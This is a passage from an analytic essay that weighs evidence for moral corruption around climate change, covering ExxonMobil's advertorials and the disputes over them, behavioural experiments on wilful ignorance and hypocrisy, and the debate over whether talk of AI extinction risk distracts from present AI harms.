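ExxonMobil's best-known defence is that it published its research and therefore hid nothing. Supran and Oreskes agree that it published the research, and wrote in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2017) that they had never accused the company of hiding it. They accuse it of misleading people who do not read scientific journals.

Vijay Swarup, ExxonMobil's vice president of research and development, made more detailed objections in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He complained that the study covered only a tiny share of the company's advertorials and that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" them, Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*.

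Supran and Oreskes answered that most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate change. They also searched the newspaper's archive again and examined 1,448 advertisements. In an addendum to their study, they report that 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 took a position on the cause of warming, and that 28 of these (72 per cent) expressed doubt. They say this strengthens their conclusion. The new sample is much harder to criticise, but the share expressing doubt fell from 81 per cent, and over all years it was only 51 per cent, because the company's tone changed after 2004. Even then, 14 of the 15 advertorials that acknowledged human-caused warming did so only by implication, usually by discussing ways to reduce emissions.

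Swarup's other objection is stronger. Until 1999 the advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal documents and scientific papers were mainly Exxon's. A contrast between what one company knew and what another said is not evidence that either was dishonest. The objection even applies to the 1988 memo. The original study describes Exxon's plan in that memo and then says that "they" ran their first climate advertorial in 1989, but that advertorial was Mobil's.

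Advertorials continued to express doubt about climate change after Exxon and Mobil merged, even though the new company had inherited what both firms knew. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position expressed doubt.

Mobil also had its own sources of information. Supran and Oreskes's *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report, which said that burning fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature and, if certain estimates were right, flood many coastal cities. In the early 1990s Mobil was paying for climate modelling at Columbia University, partly so that its scientists could get to know the leading experts. In 1995 it helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, that described the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years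 later Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody knew what role man-made greenhouse gases might play in warming. This is probably the clearest case of false witness in the archive, because the same company made both statements.

ExxonMobil also commissioned a review from Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist at Cleveland State University. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* reports her complaint that the coders were "as non-blind as could be imagined". The investigators did the coding themselves, and Oreskes had already written on Twitter in 2015 that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the documents were neither a complete set nor a random sample, according to InsideSources.

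Supran and Oreskes reply that ExxonMobil paid for the review for use in its lawsuits, and that no peer-reviewed journal has published it. These are reasons to check Neuendorf's points carefully, but they do not refute them. Much the same is true of Oreskes's tweet. Two coders who share an opinion may agree for that reason. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, Supran and Oreskes counted a 2007 advertorial as doubt because it mentioned areas of uncertainty, although it also described acting on the risks as prudent.

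But bias in the coding would have to be very large to explain the results. If a third of the 28 doubting advertorials, about nine, really belonged with those that acknowledged human-caused warming, the share acknowledging it would rise from 21 to 44 per cent, still far below the 83 per cent for peer-reviewed papers. Supran and Oreskes have published the quotations behind their decisions, so ExxonMobil could pay for a blind recoding if it expected a different result. They also say Swarup did not dispute their findings about any of the 187 documents.

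### What the courts have decided

American states, counties and cities have sued ExxonMobil over its statements about climate change, and some cite Supran and Oreskes. The claims in their complaints are allegations. Supran and Oreskes write that they cannot judge whether the company broke any law.

New York's attorney general took ExxonMobil to trial in 2019, claiming that the company had misled investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation. The judge found that the state had not proved this claim. The trial did not concern what ExxonMobil told the public about science in its advertorials.

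More recent decisions have been about whether such cases can go ahead. In January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by oil companies, including ExxonMobil, seeking to stop a suit by Honolulu. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court allowed a suit by Boulder against ExxonMobil and Suncor, another oil company, to proceed, and the companies asked the US Supreme Court to overturn that ruling. Both disputes were about whether federal law allows such claims under state law, and neither court found that the companies had deceived anyone.

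### A deceived public or a willing one?

Neuendorf also objected, correctly, that content analysis can show that a statement was misleading, but not that it misled anybody. Showing that people were misled requires evidence about the audience, and the audience matters most for Gardiner's thesis.

On one view of the Exxon case, a small group with a financial interest deceived a public that would otherwise have acted. The companies' own documents give this view some support. An Exxon communications plan from 1980 noted that future public decisions about carbon dioxide could limit the burning of fossil fuels, and Mobil's 1983 report warned of restrictions if "urgent national concern" emerged. So people in both companies thought that a worried public might well act. They may have been wrong, but they had a strong incentive to judge the public's mood correctly. Supran and Oreskes also cite an experiment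 by Cooper and Nownes in which reading a real ExxonMobil advertorial substantially affected how important people thought an issue was.

Gardiner thinks people were receptive to doubt about climate change because it suited them. The IPCC had published its conclusions, and the newspaper that ran the advertorials also reported them. Readers could see that an oil company had paid for the advertisement, which is normally a good reason to discount its claims about oil. The 1997 advertorial pandered to readers as well as misinforming them. Much of it is about their own cars, bills and jobs, and it offers them a respectable reason to keep these as they are, which suggests the companies thought such a reason would appeal to people.

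Politicians could also refuse on grounds of cost and fairness, without doubting the science. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. But industry also campaigned on cost, so the vote does not show what senators would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

The Australian writer Clive Hamilton combines the two views in *Moral Collapse in a Warming World* (2014), an essay on Gardiner's book. He distinguishes people who tell the lies, people who repeat them and people who let themselves be seduced by them. He thinks that some people spread the confusion deliberately, and that the public and its representatives welcomed it as an excuse to shirk their obligations.

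Hamilton disagrees with Gardiner about the source of the confusion. He takes Gardiner to be saying that the way forward is hard partly because we do not yet understand many of the ethical issues well. Hamilton thinks the situation is entirely clear and that the ethical winds "blow strongly in one direction". But Gardiner also writes, in a passage of the book that Di Paola quotes, that we might still find it difficult to act even if we could answer the hard ethical questions, because the storm makes us "extremely vulnerable to moral corruption". The Exxon archive supports Hamilton on the science, since the company understood the main points but told the public they were unsettled. It has little bearing on how much the present generation should sacrifice for later ones, which could be a hard question even if every oil company had been honest.

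The archive also supports the intergenerational part of Gardiner's thesis less than one might expect. In a 2010 speech, *Climate denial versus climate science*, Hamilton said that the campaign against climate science consciously copied the tobacco companies. Tobacco harmed living people, many of them customers. If the same tactics worked there, then having a product to protect is enough for a company to spread doubt, and its managers' conduct needs no special explanation involving future generations. However, smokers, like drivers, did have a reason to want the doubt to be justified.

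The right response depends on how much of the blame belongs to each side. Publishing the documents and making companies pay for false statements should help a great deal if deception was the main cause of inaction, but less if people mainly wanted an excuse, because they will find one elsewhere. The period after 2004 is a poor test of which is true. ExxonMobil's advertorials moved towards acknowledgment and governments still did not cut emissions quickly, but the company went on expressing doubt elsewhere. As late as 2013, Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, told a television interviewer that the principal causes of climate change were uncertain.

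A better test would be whether the same readers would have trusted the company if it had told them something unwelcome, such as that they had to give up their cars. If they would have asked for proof then, but did not ask for it when Mobil told them to keep driving, they had a double standard too. Archives of advertisements cannot show this because the companies never ran an advertisement with the unwelcome message. Researchers have to vary what people want to hear and test whether their beliefs change with it.

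## Experiments on ignorance, excuses and costs passed to others

Nobody can run experiments on real generations, but psychologists and economists have tested several of the mechanisms on small decisions about money. They have also built games in which one group can leave costs to the next.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a simple form of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money two people get and the other has no say. The dictator chooses between two options. In the baseline version, option A gives the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B gives each of them $5.

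In a second version, the dictators knew their own payoffs but not the recipient's. They knew only that two cases were equally likely:

| | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if interests conflict | Recipient gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Participants could click a button to find out for free which case applied. Anyone willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger would get four more had a good reason to click.

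In the baseline, 74 per cent of dictators chose the fair option. When dictators could avoid learning whether their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 37 per cent of those whose interests did conflict chose it. About half never looked, and all of them took the $6 when interests conflicted. Of those who looked, 75 per cent chose fairly, much as in the baseline.

The dictators who did not look resemble the councillor who leaves the engineer's report in a drawer. They did not know whether they were taking $4 from someone, but they knew there was an even chance of it, and people need only suspect a problem to distract themselves from it. Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

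Another version of the experiment tested shared responsibility. Two dictators decided together, and a third person did badly only if both chose selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone, and explains that no individual could be singled out for condemnation. This supports Bandura's idea of diffusion of responsibility.

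Clicking a button takes a little effort and delays the payment, which could explain why some dictators did not click it. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two paper folders marked "reveal" and "do not reveal". The dictators had to open one, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. The share of selfish choices rose from 22 per cent in the baseline to 78 per cent when the dictators could avoid the information, and 53 per cent of them avoided it.

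This replication had only 54 students, half of them dictators, so the percentages are rough. But many larger studies have used the same design. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, 40 per cent of whom avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect others. The chance to avoid this information reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. The original study had found a drop of 37 points, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appeared. Big Think points out that most of the participants came from Europe and the United States, and that they made single decisions in a laboratory.

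### How much of the ignorance is an excuse?

Taking the $6 without looking doesn't show that a dictator avoided the information on purpose. If he doesn't know which case applies, the recipient's average payoff is $3 under either option. A is then better for the dictator and no worse for the recipient, so someone who didn't click because he was bored would also choose it.

Researchers have often estimated the role of excuses by comparing how many people avoid the information with how many are selfish when they have it. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that 56 per cent of dictators in the original study looked at the information, so 44 per cent did not. In the baseline, where dictators had the information, 26 per cent were selfish. On this reasoning, the difference of 18 percentage points is the share of dictators who wanted an excuse, since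 they would have been fair if they had known.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, explain why this calculation can give a figure that is too high or too low. Some of the 26 per cent might also avoid the information to feel better about a choice they would make anyway, and some of the 18 per cent may have been lazy or confused.

In a control condition, the dictator's own payoff went to another participant. A dictator who decides between two strangers gains nothing from an excuse. If he cares about appearing fair, he can check the payoffs and choose fairly without losing any money. If he still avoids checking them, something other than the wish for an excuse must be the cause.

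Exley and Kessler ran six studies with 6,421 people, mostly online but including 222 undergraduates in a laboratory. Each study reproduced the original result, and in each some people avoided information to protect their image. But this motive explained less than half as much avoidance as the usual calculation implies. Raising the stakes tenfold, from 60 cents to $6, did not change the conclusion.

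tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, went further by giving the same 878 people several kinds of decision over ten days. Each decision left fewer reasons for not looking.

| Who receives the money | Possible reasons for not looking | Share who did not look |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | Wanting an excuse, avoiding a hard choice, inattention | 22.5% |
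| Two charities, with a choice between a fair split and a larger total | Avoiding a hard choice, inattention | 20.4% |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% |

People avoided information almost as often when their own money was not at stake as when it was. The researchers classed people as likely excuse-seekers if they avoided information only when their own money was at stake, and gave to the charity when they could see its payoff but not when they could avoid seeing it. About 21 per cent of those who avoided information when their own money was at stake fitted this pattern, or roughly 5 per cent of all participants.

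This may be an underestimate. It leaves out people who were selfish both times, some of whom may have chosen ignorance to spare themselves guilt. Including all of them raises the share to about 40 per cent. The researchers also inferred motives from behaviour, and the people who dropped out were less generous than those who stayed.

Inattention cannot fully explain why people remain ignorant of how their choices affect others, though. Grossman and van der Weele (2017) found two behaviours that bored participants would be unlikely to show. Many looked at the other person's payoff after they had decided but not before, and some paid to remain ignorant.

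If people use excuses when they break a norm they accept, they should not need them where the norm is weak. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports that the effect did not appear in a bribery game, and notes that in some settings people may not see taking the largest bribe as a serious breach of a norm. This fits Gardiner's view that only people who care have a use for excuses, although one null result in a different game could have other explanations.

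Some people avoid knowledge because they want an excuse, but many who appear to do this are tired, confused or reluctant to make a hard choice. When the public seems wilfully ignorant about the climate, the causes are probably similarly mixed.

### Doubt about unwelcome facts

People can also be biased about facts they have already seen. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same case file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Some pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and others learned them afterwards. Among pairs who knew their sides first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

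The order matters because knowing one's side can affect how one reads. The students who learned their side early could dwell on what helped them, and they formed different views of what was fair. This is good evidence of selective attention by people who did not intend to deceive anyone.

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people doubt bad news more than good news. Participants dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to find out whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The researchers told some people that no change was good news and others that it was bad. Those who got the bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Some extra caution about alarming news is sensible, so the study is stronger evidence that people apply different standards than that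 those standards are unreasonable.

Unlike those two studies, *A Representative Survey Experiment of Motivated Climate Change Denial* (2024), by Lasse Stötzer and Florian Zimmermann, tested the idea directly on climate change, using a representative sample of 4,000 American adults. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, according to the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024). Members of one group divided $20 between two organisations that fight climate change, while members of the other could keep the $20 for themselves.

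Nearly half of the second group kept the money. If people deny climate change to justify such choices, this group should have expressed more doubt about it afterwards, but it did not. Two further experiments had consistent results, according to *What motivates climate change denial?* (2024), an account by IZA, the institute where Zimmermann is a research director.

The study compared the two groups as wholes, which differed only by chance and by the temptation. Comparing the people who kept the money with those who gave it away would have been less reliable, because they may have had different views on the climate to begin with.

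The comparison makes an effect harder to see, because only the people in the second group who kept the money had anything to justify. If half the group kept it, and doing so turned 6 in every 100 of those people into doubters, the two groups would differ by only 3 percentage points. A $20 decision may also be too small to shift an opinion people have held for years. A driver or an oil worker has far more at stake, and has had much longer to find justifications.

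Despite these points, the study is still evidence against the idea that people come to deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour, and it is the best direct test of that idea. Small amounts of money were enough to produce wilful ignorance in the dictator games, so anyone who accepts that evidence should not dismiss this study because the sum was small. Stötzer and Zimmermann looked for the effect in a large sample, under conditions that should have favoured it, and were surprised not to find it.

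The finding counts less against other excuses. Someone who keeps $20 can accept the science and still tell himself that the sum is too small to matter, that he needs it more than the charity does, or that governments should pay. John Dashwood similarly acknowledged his promise but reduced what it required. An experiment could test for such excuses by asking people who had been able to keep the money how much individuals ought to do about climate change and whether one donation makes a difference. If their answers also matched those of the other group, it would be hard to maintain that ordinary people distort their views of climate change to excuse such choices.

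Stötzer and Zimmermann did find some indications of a different kind of motivated reasoning, where denial is part of a group's political identity. People who reason this way are protecting their place among friends and allies more than their money. Gardiner's account starts from the gains of a whole generation, so it does not explain why one political group denies the science and another accepts it. The University of Bonn suggests that if identity is the main cause, such people are unlikely to care what researchers say. Otherwise, plain information may correct many false beliefs.

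### Appearing fair without being fair

Daniel Batson and colleagues tested hypocrisy in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). They asked each student to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The students were led to believe that the other participant, who did not exist, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance.

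In one of the studies, the researchers told students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance at the better task, for example by flipping a coin, and provided a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it. Nine of those ten took the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip.

With a fair coin, at least nine out of ten people would win only about 1 per cent of the time. Some of the students must have flipped the coin, lost, and ignored the result. They might have flipped again, or decided afterwards that tails meant they had won. In a later paper, *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues labelled the sides of the coin to remove that second excuse, and most of those who flipped still got the better task.

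The students who flipped the coin closely match the definition of hypocrisy. They adopted a fair procedure, which let them think of themselves as fair, but they didn't let it guide what they did. One of the later studies put participants in front of a mirror, a common way of making people compare their behaviour with their own standards. Those who flipped the coin in that condition gave themselves the better task only half the time, the rate expected from a fair coin. This suggests that the hypocrites in the earlier studies had avoided this comparison.

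The studies used small samples of students and trivial stakes. Nobody knows which individuals cheated, because a few participants would have won the toss honestly. But the studies show people using a moral procedure as cover, whereas most evidence about hypocrisy shows only that words and deeds differ.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people resent hypocrites for misleading them, because someone who condemns a wrong gives the impression that he doesn't commit it. The gap between words and deeds may not explain the resentment by itself, since weakness of will also involves such a gap.

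In five studies, participants read about characters who condemned a wrong. They took the condemnation as evidence that the character did not commit that wrong, and found it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied outright about their own conduct. They did not think badly of a character who condemned something and admitted to doing it himself, but admitting to an unrelated fault did not spare him their disapproval.

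These results support the distinction between the hypocritical council and the weak-willed one, because people objected to undeserved credit, not to inconsistency itself. They also suggest why an institution might prefer a plaque to a plain promise, since condemning the neglect of future generations may win it more trust than any statement about its own budget. The results don't show how many people are hypocrites.

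### Costs left to the next group

In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues built a game much closer to Gardiner's model. Each generation has five players who share a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five players if the group takes no more than 50 in total; otherwise, the next generation gets nothing. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

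When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, because a minority took far more than their share. Most players had left enough for the next generation. If two players in three take 10 units and the others take 20, a group of five stays within the limit only when everyone takes 10, which happens about 13 per cent of the time.

The players then voted. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five proposals. A group that proposes 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 takes 50 units in total and saves the pool, whereas individual decisions would have taken 70. With the same mixture of players as before, the median would be sustainable about 79 per cent of the time. In the experiment, groups that voted saved the pool consistently. The vote also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

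The pool lasted only if the vote bound everyone. When the vote bound only some members of a group, the rest could still take 20 each.

Most players took less than they could have for the sake of people who could never repay them. This supports Gardiner's claim that people have intergenerational concerns, but his second claim, PIP2, does not describe how most individuals in the game behaved. The game also shows that a generation can ruin its successors without any distortion of moral thinking, because the players who took 20 didn't need an excuse and the others couldn't stop them.

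Voting worked in Hauser and colleagues' experiment because most players already wanted to restrain themselves. If the median voter in a real country cares more about cheap fuel than about protecting people in 2200, a binding vote will impose that preference on the minority who would have done more. Excuses could matter a great deal here, because they might turn a majority for restraint into a minority. The experiment made the consequences so plain that players had little to make excuses about.

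Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues tried a different remedy in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three people discussed two options, one of which paid them more but reduced what the next group could earn. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to speak for future generations. Sixty per cent of these groups chose the other, sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

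The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the discussion. One explanation is that the ordinary groups had overlooked later generations, and giving one member the job of speaking for them corrected this selective attention. Another is that participants could tell from the instruction what the researchers hoped to see. Both may be true. A city council that appointed a spokesman for the future would also signal that it expected members to listen to him, but they would have far more to lose by listening than the few hundred yen at stake in the experiment.

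### Limited worry and technical fixes

Psychologists have proposed an innocent explanation for some apparent distraction. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which Elke Weber applied to climate change in 2006, people can worry only so much, so concern about one danger displaces concern about another. If this is right, people who worry less about climate change during a recession have not necessarily chosen to ignore it.

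In *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions* (2021), Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019, before the pandemic, and in June 2020, during it. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants regarded climate change as a bigger threat than the virus.

Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later separated worry from attention in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023). They found that attention to the pandemic displaced attention to climate change, but worry about one did not reduce worry about the other. This is a useful distinction for Gardiner's list, since distraction works on attention. A person can stay worried about the climate and still hear and talk about it less. (Researchers have run similar tests on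 whether talk of extinction by AI displaces concern about its present harms.)

Neither study shows that anyone directed attention elsewhere to avoid a demand. A pandemic really is urgent, and turning to it is triage.

Complacency is easier to test because researchers can give people a reason to be complacent. Several teams have told participants about geoengineering and measured whether this reduced their support for emission cuts, with conflicting results.

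In *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 Germans the chance to spend real money on emission reductions, after telling some of them about putting particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. Those who were told about the technique paid for more reductions than those who were not. The data suggested that they saw it as a threat, which made climate change seem more serious.

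In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (2019), Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues tested how different descriptions of geoengineering affected Americans' views on climate change. People who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and supported emission cuts less. Describing it as a small part of the solution weakened the effect. But describing it as disastrous also lowered support for cuts, and complacency cannot explain that result.

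Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found a similar result in *The Influence of Learning about Carbon Dioxide Removal on Support for Mitigation Policies* (2017). Learning about removing carbon dioxide from the air indirectly lowered support for emissions cuts by making climate change seem less threatening.

Even a clear drop in support would not prove complacency, because it is sensible to worry slightly less if a technical fix would remove a tenth of the danger. To prove complacency, an experiment would have to show that people relax more than the fix justifies, or that they relax just as much when told it probably won't work.

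The German participants also had no power over climate policy. Ministers can fund research into a fix instead of cutting emissions even if they don't believe the fix has lowered the risk, so experiments on the public provide little evidence about them.

### Which mechanisms have support

A study gives direct support if it varied people's stake in a conclusion, or offered them a way to avoid a demand, and observed the conduct that the definition describes. The evidence is uneven by this standard.

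| Mechanism | Support from experiments | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Direct, where people avoid information | Inattention and dislike of hard choices explain much of it |
| Selective attention | Direct, in disputes over money | Not tested on costs to later generations |
| Hypocrisy | Direct | Small samples and trivial stakes |
| Unreasonable doubt | Direct for personal health, none for climate change | The best climate study found no effect |
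| Complacency | Indirect and mixed | Some studies found the opposite |
| Delusion | Indirect at most | The same climate study counts against it |
| Pandering | Indirect | Listeners can want excuses without speakers supplying them |
| False witness | Indirect, from cheating with the coin | Nobody testified to anything |

These experiments provide little evidence of pandering and false witness, partly because both need a speaker and an audience, and most of the experiments study one person making a choice. Documents such as Mobil's are better evidence of both. None of the experiments tested unwarranted deference.

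These games differ greatly from relations between generations. In nearly all of them, the people who bear the cost are alive and will collect their money soon afterwards. Participants may treat them better than people who will be born in a century, or worse, since none of them are the participants' grandchildren. The harm is also certain once the payoffs are known, so a player who takes 20 units from a pool of 100 cannot use the need for more research on whether the pool refills as an excuse.

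Short games also leave out the effects of repetition. Gardiner worries that a society gradually comes to accept bad arguments through years of speeches, habits and education. Participants in the study by tho Pesch and colleagues avoided information less often in later rounds, the opposite of what he might fear. But the study lasted only ten days, and the participants weren't talking to one another.

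Researchers could get somewhat closer by letting each group in Hauser's game write an explanation of its decision for the next group. If groups that took too much passed on excuses, and later groups that read them took more than groups that read nothing, the experiment would show excuses spreading to people who did not invent them.

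## Does talk of extinction by AI distract from present harms?

The accusation of distraction also comes up in a dispute between two groups who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm done by existing systems, such as biased hiring and lending decisions. Researchers in AI safety mostly study whether more capable systems might escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone.

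Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were already complaining in 2022 that talk of extinction by AI distracts from present harms. The complaint became a public quarrel in 2023, when more than 500 scientists, company heads and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### The two accusations

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that extinction makes headlines, so people give it too much weight and pay less attention to present harm. They cite a preliminary study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also mention biased policing and hiring software, misinformation, lost privacy and the replacement of human artists. Much of this harm falls on people who were already badly off, and Jecker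 and colleagues worry that AI will give more power to those who already have it.

Some critics also see a conflict of interest, because companies that make money from AI have become leading sources of advice on its ethics. Others say that warnings of extinction attract investors by making the technology look powerful, and that the warnings help a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation. An editorial in *Nature* made both of these points in 2023.

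Others make the opposite accusation, that critics call the warnings a distraction to avoid answering them. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who describes himself as closer to the safety side, complains in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the critics seldom explain what is wrong with the arguments for taking extinction seriously. He expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such calls came from AI ethics. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objects that *Nature*'s editors dismissed the concerns of leading scientists as fearmongering without assembling comparable expertise on the other side.

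The charge against the warnings combines four claims, each of which could be true or false by itself:

- Attention, money and legislative time for AI's dangers are limited, so one concern can grow only at another's expense.
- Attention has in fact moved from present harms to extinction.
- Laws and budgets have followed it.
- Somebody intended this.

A sincerely frightened scientist may distract from present harms without meaning to, if his interview pushes a story about biased hiring software off the front page. A company head may warn of extinction in the hope that regulators will leave his current products alone, but instead persuade them to regulate him sooner. Either warning could be true, so a speaker's motives and the effect of his warning don't settle whether AI could cause extinction.

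### Is there a fixed amount of attention?

Häggström considers two possibilities. People may have a fixed amount of attention for AI's dangers, in which case attention to extinction leaves less for bias. Or warnings of extinction might make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, including bias.

Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. After the warnings about extinction, it prints 150 a year, 90 about present harms and 60 about extinction. Critics would be right that the share about present harms has fallen, from 80 to 60 per cent, even though defenders could correctly reply that the number has risen.

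Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings. If the warnings caused all the extra coverage, they added ten articles about present harms. But perhaps the release of ChatGPT would have raised the total to 150 even without the warnings, with the same share about present harms as before. Present harms would then have had 120 articles, so the warnings reduced their coverage by 30.

Häggström cites an early review of several indicators, which showed attention and resources for AI ethics rising in the months after the warnings of spring 2023, though he admits that other things could explain the rise. He also cites an experiment from that year by Friedrich, which avoids this problem by controlling what people read. Participants who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support action on the problems that AI ethics studies.

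### What the experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

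Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction by AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Only participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

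Reading about extinction made people readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. It had these effects on how they rated present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
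| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Significant if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative, but only one of the seven is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four should reach statistical significance by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 just missed significance. Study 3, which tested the same question on more people, found a small rise that could easily have been chance. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 remained significant after the correction.

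Even the fall in Study 2 may not have been caused by distraction. Someone who has just read about human extinction may think about deepfakes as much as before but score them at 7 instead of 8 because he now has a different idea of what deserves a 10.

Campaigners have also found that extinction holds the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas talk of jobs, relationships and mental health makes people more concerned about AI. If they are right, people who worry about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

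### What a survey cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't refute the claim that talk of extinction by AI distracts from present harms, because they measured concern and distraction affects attention. Attention can fall without concern falling too, as when the pandemic drew attention away from climate change without making people less worried about it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that distraction sometimes happens but goes too far in treating the experiments as a refutation of the claim about AI.

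A questionnaire is also a poor way to detect distraction, because asking people about a subject makes them think about it, even if they had stopped. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms.

Parliaments and foundations also have to divide limited time and money, whereas survey participants can rate both dangers 9 out of 10. If a committee has ten days for hearings and spends six on extinction, it has four left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias. A foundation that spends a million dollars on extinction risk cannot spend that money on present harms. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage, which may change what officials, journalists and donors regard as the serious topic.

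Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about the two kinds of risk should not be "either-or". That is sensible advice for newspaper readers, but someone who sets a committee's timetable often has to choose between them.

### Research, money and laws

Research conferences are one place to check whether work on extinction is crowding out work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,959 as purely about ethics, 2,874 as purely about safety and 609 as mixed. Ethics was clearly still a major topic. "Safety" here also includes work on making systems more robust, so fewer than 2,874 of the pure safety papers were about extinction.

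They also found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. This makes it less likely that safety research grew by taking ethics researchers away from their work, although the two fields may still compete for grants. The camps may be less separate than they appear, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both.

Few researchers argue about this in print. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to sort about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics by how they dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement" and only 32 papers as radical confrontation, which was more common among ethics papers. The paper describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but it gives the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentions the other field. Someone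 who measures bias in hiring software has no particular reason to bring up extinction, so leaving it out need not be a refusal.

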